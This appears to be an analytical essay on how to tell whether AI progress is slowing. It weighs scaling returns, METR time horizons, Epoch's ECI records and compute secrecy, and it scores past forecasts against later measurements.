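The clearest sign of falling returns would be several developers using much more compute and getting much less improvement than earlier scaling predicted. Suppose three of them each train a model with ten times the compute of their last one, change nothing else, and find that the horizon grows 1.3-fold instead of 2.8-fold. That would mean γ had dropped from 0.45 to about 0.1.

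A single result that suggests progress is slowing could come from a botched training run. If three developers each had an independent one-in-five chance of botching a run, all three would do so less than 1% of the time. The real chance is somewhat higher, because developers copy each other's methods and can make the same mistake.

Even a fairly controlled comparison can exaggerate a slowdown. To estimate γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both families over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off slightly at the top. Part of the levelling occurred because Meta trained every Llama model on the same text, which was too little for the largest one. After the researchers corrected for this, a single slope explained 95% of the variation instead of 91%.

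Some levelling remained. When the researchers let γ decline to match it, they projected that slower compute growth would delay week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. The levelling suggests falling returns, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two families of models.

In mid-2025, frontier models briefly seemed to show the full pattern of a slowdown, when GPT-5 beat two models trained with more compute, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra has since used more compute than any of the three and scored 19 points above GPT-5. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has stopped. But Astra also had another year of better methods, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the extra compute contributed.

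### Why outsiders seldom see this

Most developers of leading models keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores lists training compute for open models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP), but not for GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, "speculative", so the true value could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That range is too wide to show that GPT-5 used more training compute than GPT-4.

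Developers also choose what to release, which makes falling returns harder to notice. If a very large training run disappoints, the company can cancel the model, release it under a modest name, or use it only to generate training data for a smaller one. Outsiders then see the successes and perhaps an unusually long gap between releases. Strong models can be hidden too, as when Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners.

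Outside evaluators with access to internal information could solve the problem, but only if they can publish what they find. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing most of its best evidence.

Perplexity, the exponential of a model's loss, may be a better measure. If companies published it alongside training compute, outsiders could check directly whether the scaling law still held. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks perplexity might also be the key to coordinating a slowdown in AI development, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. But an agreement to hold back would itself flatten the capability charts, and someone who didn't know about it could easily mistake the result for a plateau.

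### The case for expecting an end

Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they reach the edge. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about 2023, argues that AI will "quite soon" meet its own limits in chips, algorithms, data and the speed of real-world experiments. It adds that reaching any one of these limits is enough to end exponential growth.

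Growth towards a ceiling often follows a logistic curve. If y is the present level, K the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, then

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

For a quantity that starts out doubling every four months, this gives:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months | 100x |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 10x |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 4x |
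| 50% | 8 months | 2x |
| 90% | 40 months | 1.1x |

If horizons follow a logistic curve, the doubling time is only 11% longer than at the start when they reach a tenth of the ceiling. ErnestScribbler changed METR's estimate of the doubling time by almost that much just by treating the human completion times differently. Such a slowdown would probably become visible only when less than one order of magnitude remains, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is poor evidence that no ceiling is near.

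The early part of a growth curve can't reliably show whether a ceiling is near. METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its data because small differences in the early part produce "wildly different" ceilings. A test's limits can also make progress appear to level off. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so measured horizons could have levelled off while real ones kept rising.

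The cost of scaling is a firmer reason to expect a slowdown. AI capital spending that started at $1 trillion and grew 2.7x a year would exceed the world's current annual output in about five years. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the university's long-running AI100 study concluded in November that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in American stocks in 2025. That much dependence on one company makes a sudden cut in investment more plausible, but this is evidence about inputs and only weak evidence of what larger training runs would achieve.

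Researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, as in the forum post's example of sorting. To sort n items, bubble sort (1956) takes about n² steps and quicksort (1959) typically takes about n × log₂ n. For a million items, bubble sort takes about 10¹² steps and quicksort about 2 × 10⁷, a gain of nearly five orders of magnitude in three years. Later improvements have been slight. But mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing items can do much better than quicksort, and nobody has a comparable theorem for learning. One reader gave the human brain as a counterexample, and the poster conceded that the argument about algorithms was the weakest of the set.

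Some abilities may be slow to appear because they are hard. In July 2026 Stewart described a new Epoch AI benchmark, EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from their mistakes when they play a complex board game repeatedly, and the models showed little sign of doing so. If such abilities barely improve for years while models reach near-top scores on easier tests, sceptics will have a good case that developers took the easy gains first.

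### Checking the causes one by one

The best reply to the argument from flattening curves is that forecasters can estimate the limits on several causes of AI progress and calculate how long growth would take to reach them, rather than guess from the shape of the curve. The calculation is the same as for bacteria growing in a dish. If they cover a thousandth of the dish and double every 20 minutes, they will fill it in about ten doublings, or 200 minutes.

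Chips and power look sufficient until about 2028, perhaps 2030. Training text is running short, but there are partial substitutes. The easy early growth of reinforcement learning is probably ending. Nobody knows how much further software can improve.

Checking each possible cause of a slowdown separately makes a forecast easier to correct. Before GPT-5 came out, one Effective Altruism Forum author gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of training chips would slow sharply right after it. The author reasoned that a training run ten times larger would need a data centre drawing 1 to 2.5 GW, and none existed. Readers can now check that reasoning against the New Carlisle site, which draws 1.1 GW.

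*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* also made one identifiable mistake, which was to underestimate how much developers could do without more data. It correctly predicted that data would become scarce, and it expected only small gains from text that developers had not yet used. It noted that programs for Go and chess avoid the shortage because they generate their own experience in a perfect simulation. Mathematics and programming turned out to have a similar advantage because their answers can be checked.

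### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in early 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months.

A rule that declared a plateau after six months without a new record would have given a false alarm in September 2023. The timing of the recovery is even more awkward for such rules. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score became 90% faster in April 2024, so the commentators who thought AI had stalled that June were speaking about two months after it sped up. (METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, 40%, and dates it to October.)

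There was also a good deal of progress during the flat spell. Other companies were catching up with GPT-4, so the typical leading model was improving even though no model set a new record. The record is a slow indicator when one company is far ahead, because it measures only the best model.

Today, a year without a new record would be much stronger evidence. If leads ended at random with a median of seven weeks, a lead would last six months about 8% of the time and a full year about 0.6% of the time. Actual leads have varied less in length than they would at random, so a six-month gap would be surprising. The calculation assumes that companies keep releasing their best models.

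### How past forecasts have done

In early 2026 a LessWrong author predicted that the growth of time horizons would start to slow that year and return to the old seven-month doubling time in 2027, because developers would run out of cheap ways to scale up reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, from November 2025, is a convenient starting point for a check:

| Path over the following year | Horizon in November 2026 |
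|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 52 hours |
| Slowing steadily from 3.5 to 7 months | 25 to 29 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 16 hours |
| METR's measurement | up to 27 hours |

The forecast looks very accurate on this comparison, but METR's own estimate of the current doubling time is 3.6 months, which would mean no slowdown. The comparison's two endpoints come from different sets of tasks, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, while starting from the bottom of that model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, gives less than four.

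METR's fit uses many models, so it is better evidence than any pair of them, and the ECI has also been above its trend. The forecast was therefore probably wrong about 2026, though less clearly than the 3.6-month figure suggests. It could still be right about reinforcement learning. The author thought models would need horizons of around six months before they could double the pace of a company's research. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI began to speed up research by nearly that much far sooner, and this may have offset a slowdown elsewhere.

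Other dated forecasts come from a discussion of METR's results that began in 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdko noted that GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes. The curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress from the AI Futures Project, reached four hours by the end of 2025. tdko doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and none did. Another participant expected horizons to fall behind even the slower trend, which doubles every seven months, before they reached 8 to 16 hours. Horizons reached about 12 hours in February 2026, well ahead of that trend.

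One of the scenario's creators agreed in the same discussion that progress was slower than in *AI 2027*. By November 2026, however, the group had calculated that METR's findings at Anthropic imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months earlier than in the scenario (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Under three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

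| Forecast | Made | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | April 2025 | Too fast, at about 75% |
| tdko: no model with eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025 | August 2025 | Right |
| Participant in the same discussion: horizons fall behind the slow trend before 8 to 16 hours | 2025 | Wrong |
| Cotra: a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Close, at up to 27 hours in November |
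| Cotra, revised: over 100 hours | March 2026 | Probably too high |
| LessWrong author: horizon growth starts to slow in 2026 | Early 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Lifland and colleagues: under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | August 2026 | Too slow, if METR is right |

Sceptics did well when they denied that a particular leap was coming, but badly when they expected the trend to slow. Believers have sometimes predicted too much progress and sometimes too little. Cotra's two forecasts are the most instructive, because the first extended a trend and the second reacted to one impressive model.

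How accurate a forecast looks also depends on what is measured. Naam finds that *AI 2027* overstates the horizon (the length of job that models complete reliably) on OpenAI's real internal work by a factor of 111. The same scenario can still underestimate AI's effect on research at Anthropic.

Lifland and colleagues now all think an AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecast will be easy to check because it has a date and a stated exception.

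### Signs to watch

On the ECI, the trend line from before Claude Fable 5.2 reaches about 182 in November 2027. If the record is still near 175 by then, progress will have run at half the old rate for a year, even allowing for the head start from Fable 5.2's score of 174. Other observations would help establish the cause of the slowdown.

| Sign | What it would show | Strength | How it could mislead |
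|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers use ten times the compute and gain far less than scaling predicts | Falling returns | Very strong | Poor data or rushed post-training could spoil several runs |
| Loss on a fixed set of text falls less than the scaling law predicts | Falling returns to pre-training | Strong | Post-training can still raise ability |
| Training compute grows well below 5x a year | Slower inputs | Strong for inputs, moderate for capability | Better methods can compensate, and estimates are rough |
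| The ECI stays well below its trend for a year, across companies | A general slowdown of either kind | Strong | Developers may have moved to skills the index omits |
| Scores on real work stay flat while benchmarks rise | Benchmark gains don't carry over | Strong for usefulness | Employees may give better models harder work |
| Nobody sets a new ECI record for six months | A possible slowdown | Moderate | GPT-4 led for a year, and companies may withhold models |
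| The horizon's doubling time lengthens | A slowdown in software tasks | Moderate | The test may lack long tasks, and its scale is uneven |
| Developers have the chips for larger runs but don't attempt them | They expect little from scale | Moderate | Another use of compute may simply pay better for a while |
| AI companies' revenue stops growing | Newer models add little value, and investment may fall | Moderate | A recession or a price war would look similar |
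| One flagship model disappoints | Very little | Weak | It may be a small run with a big name |
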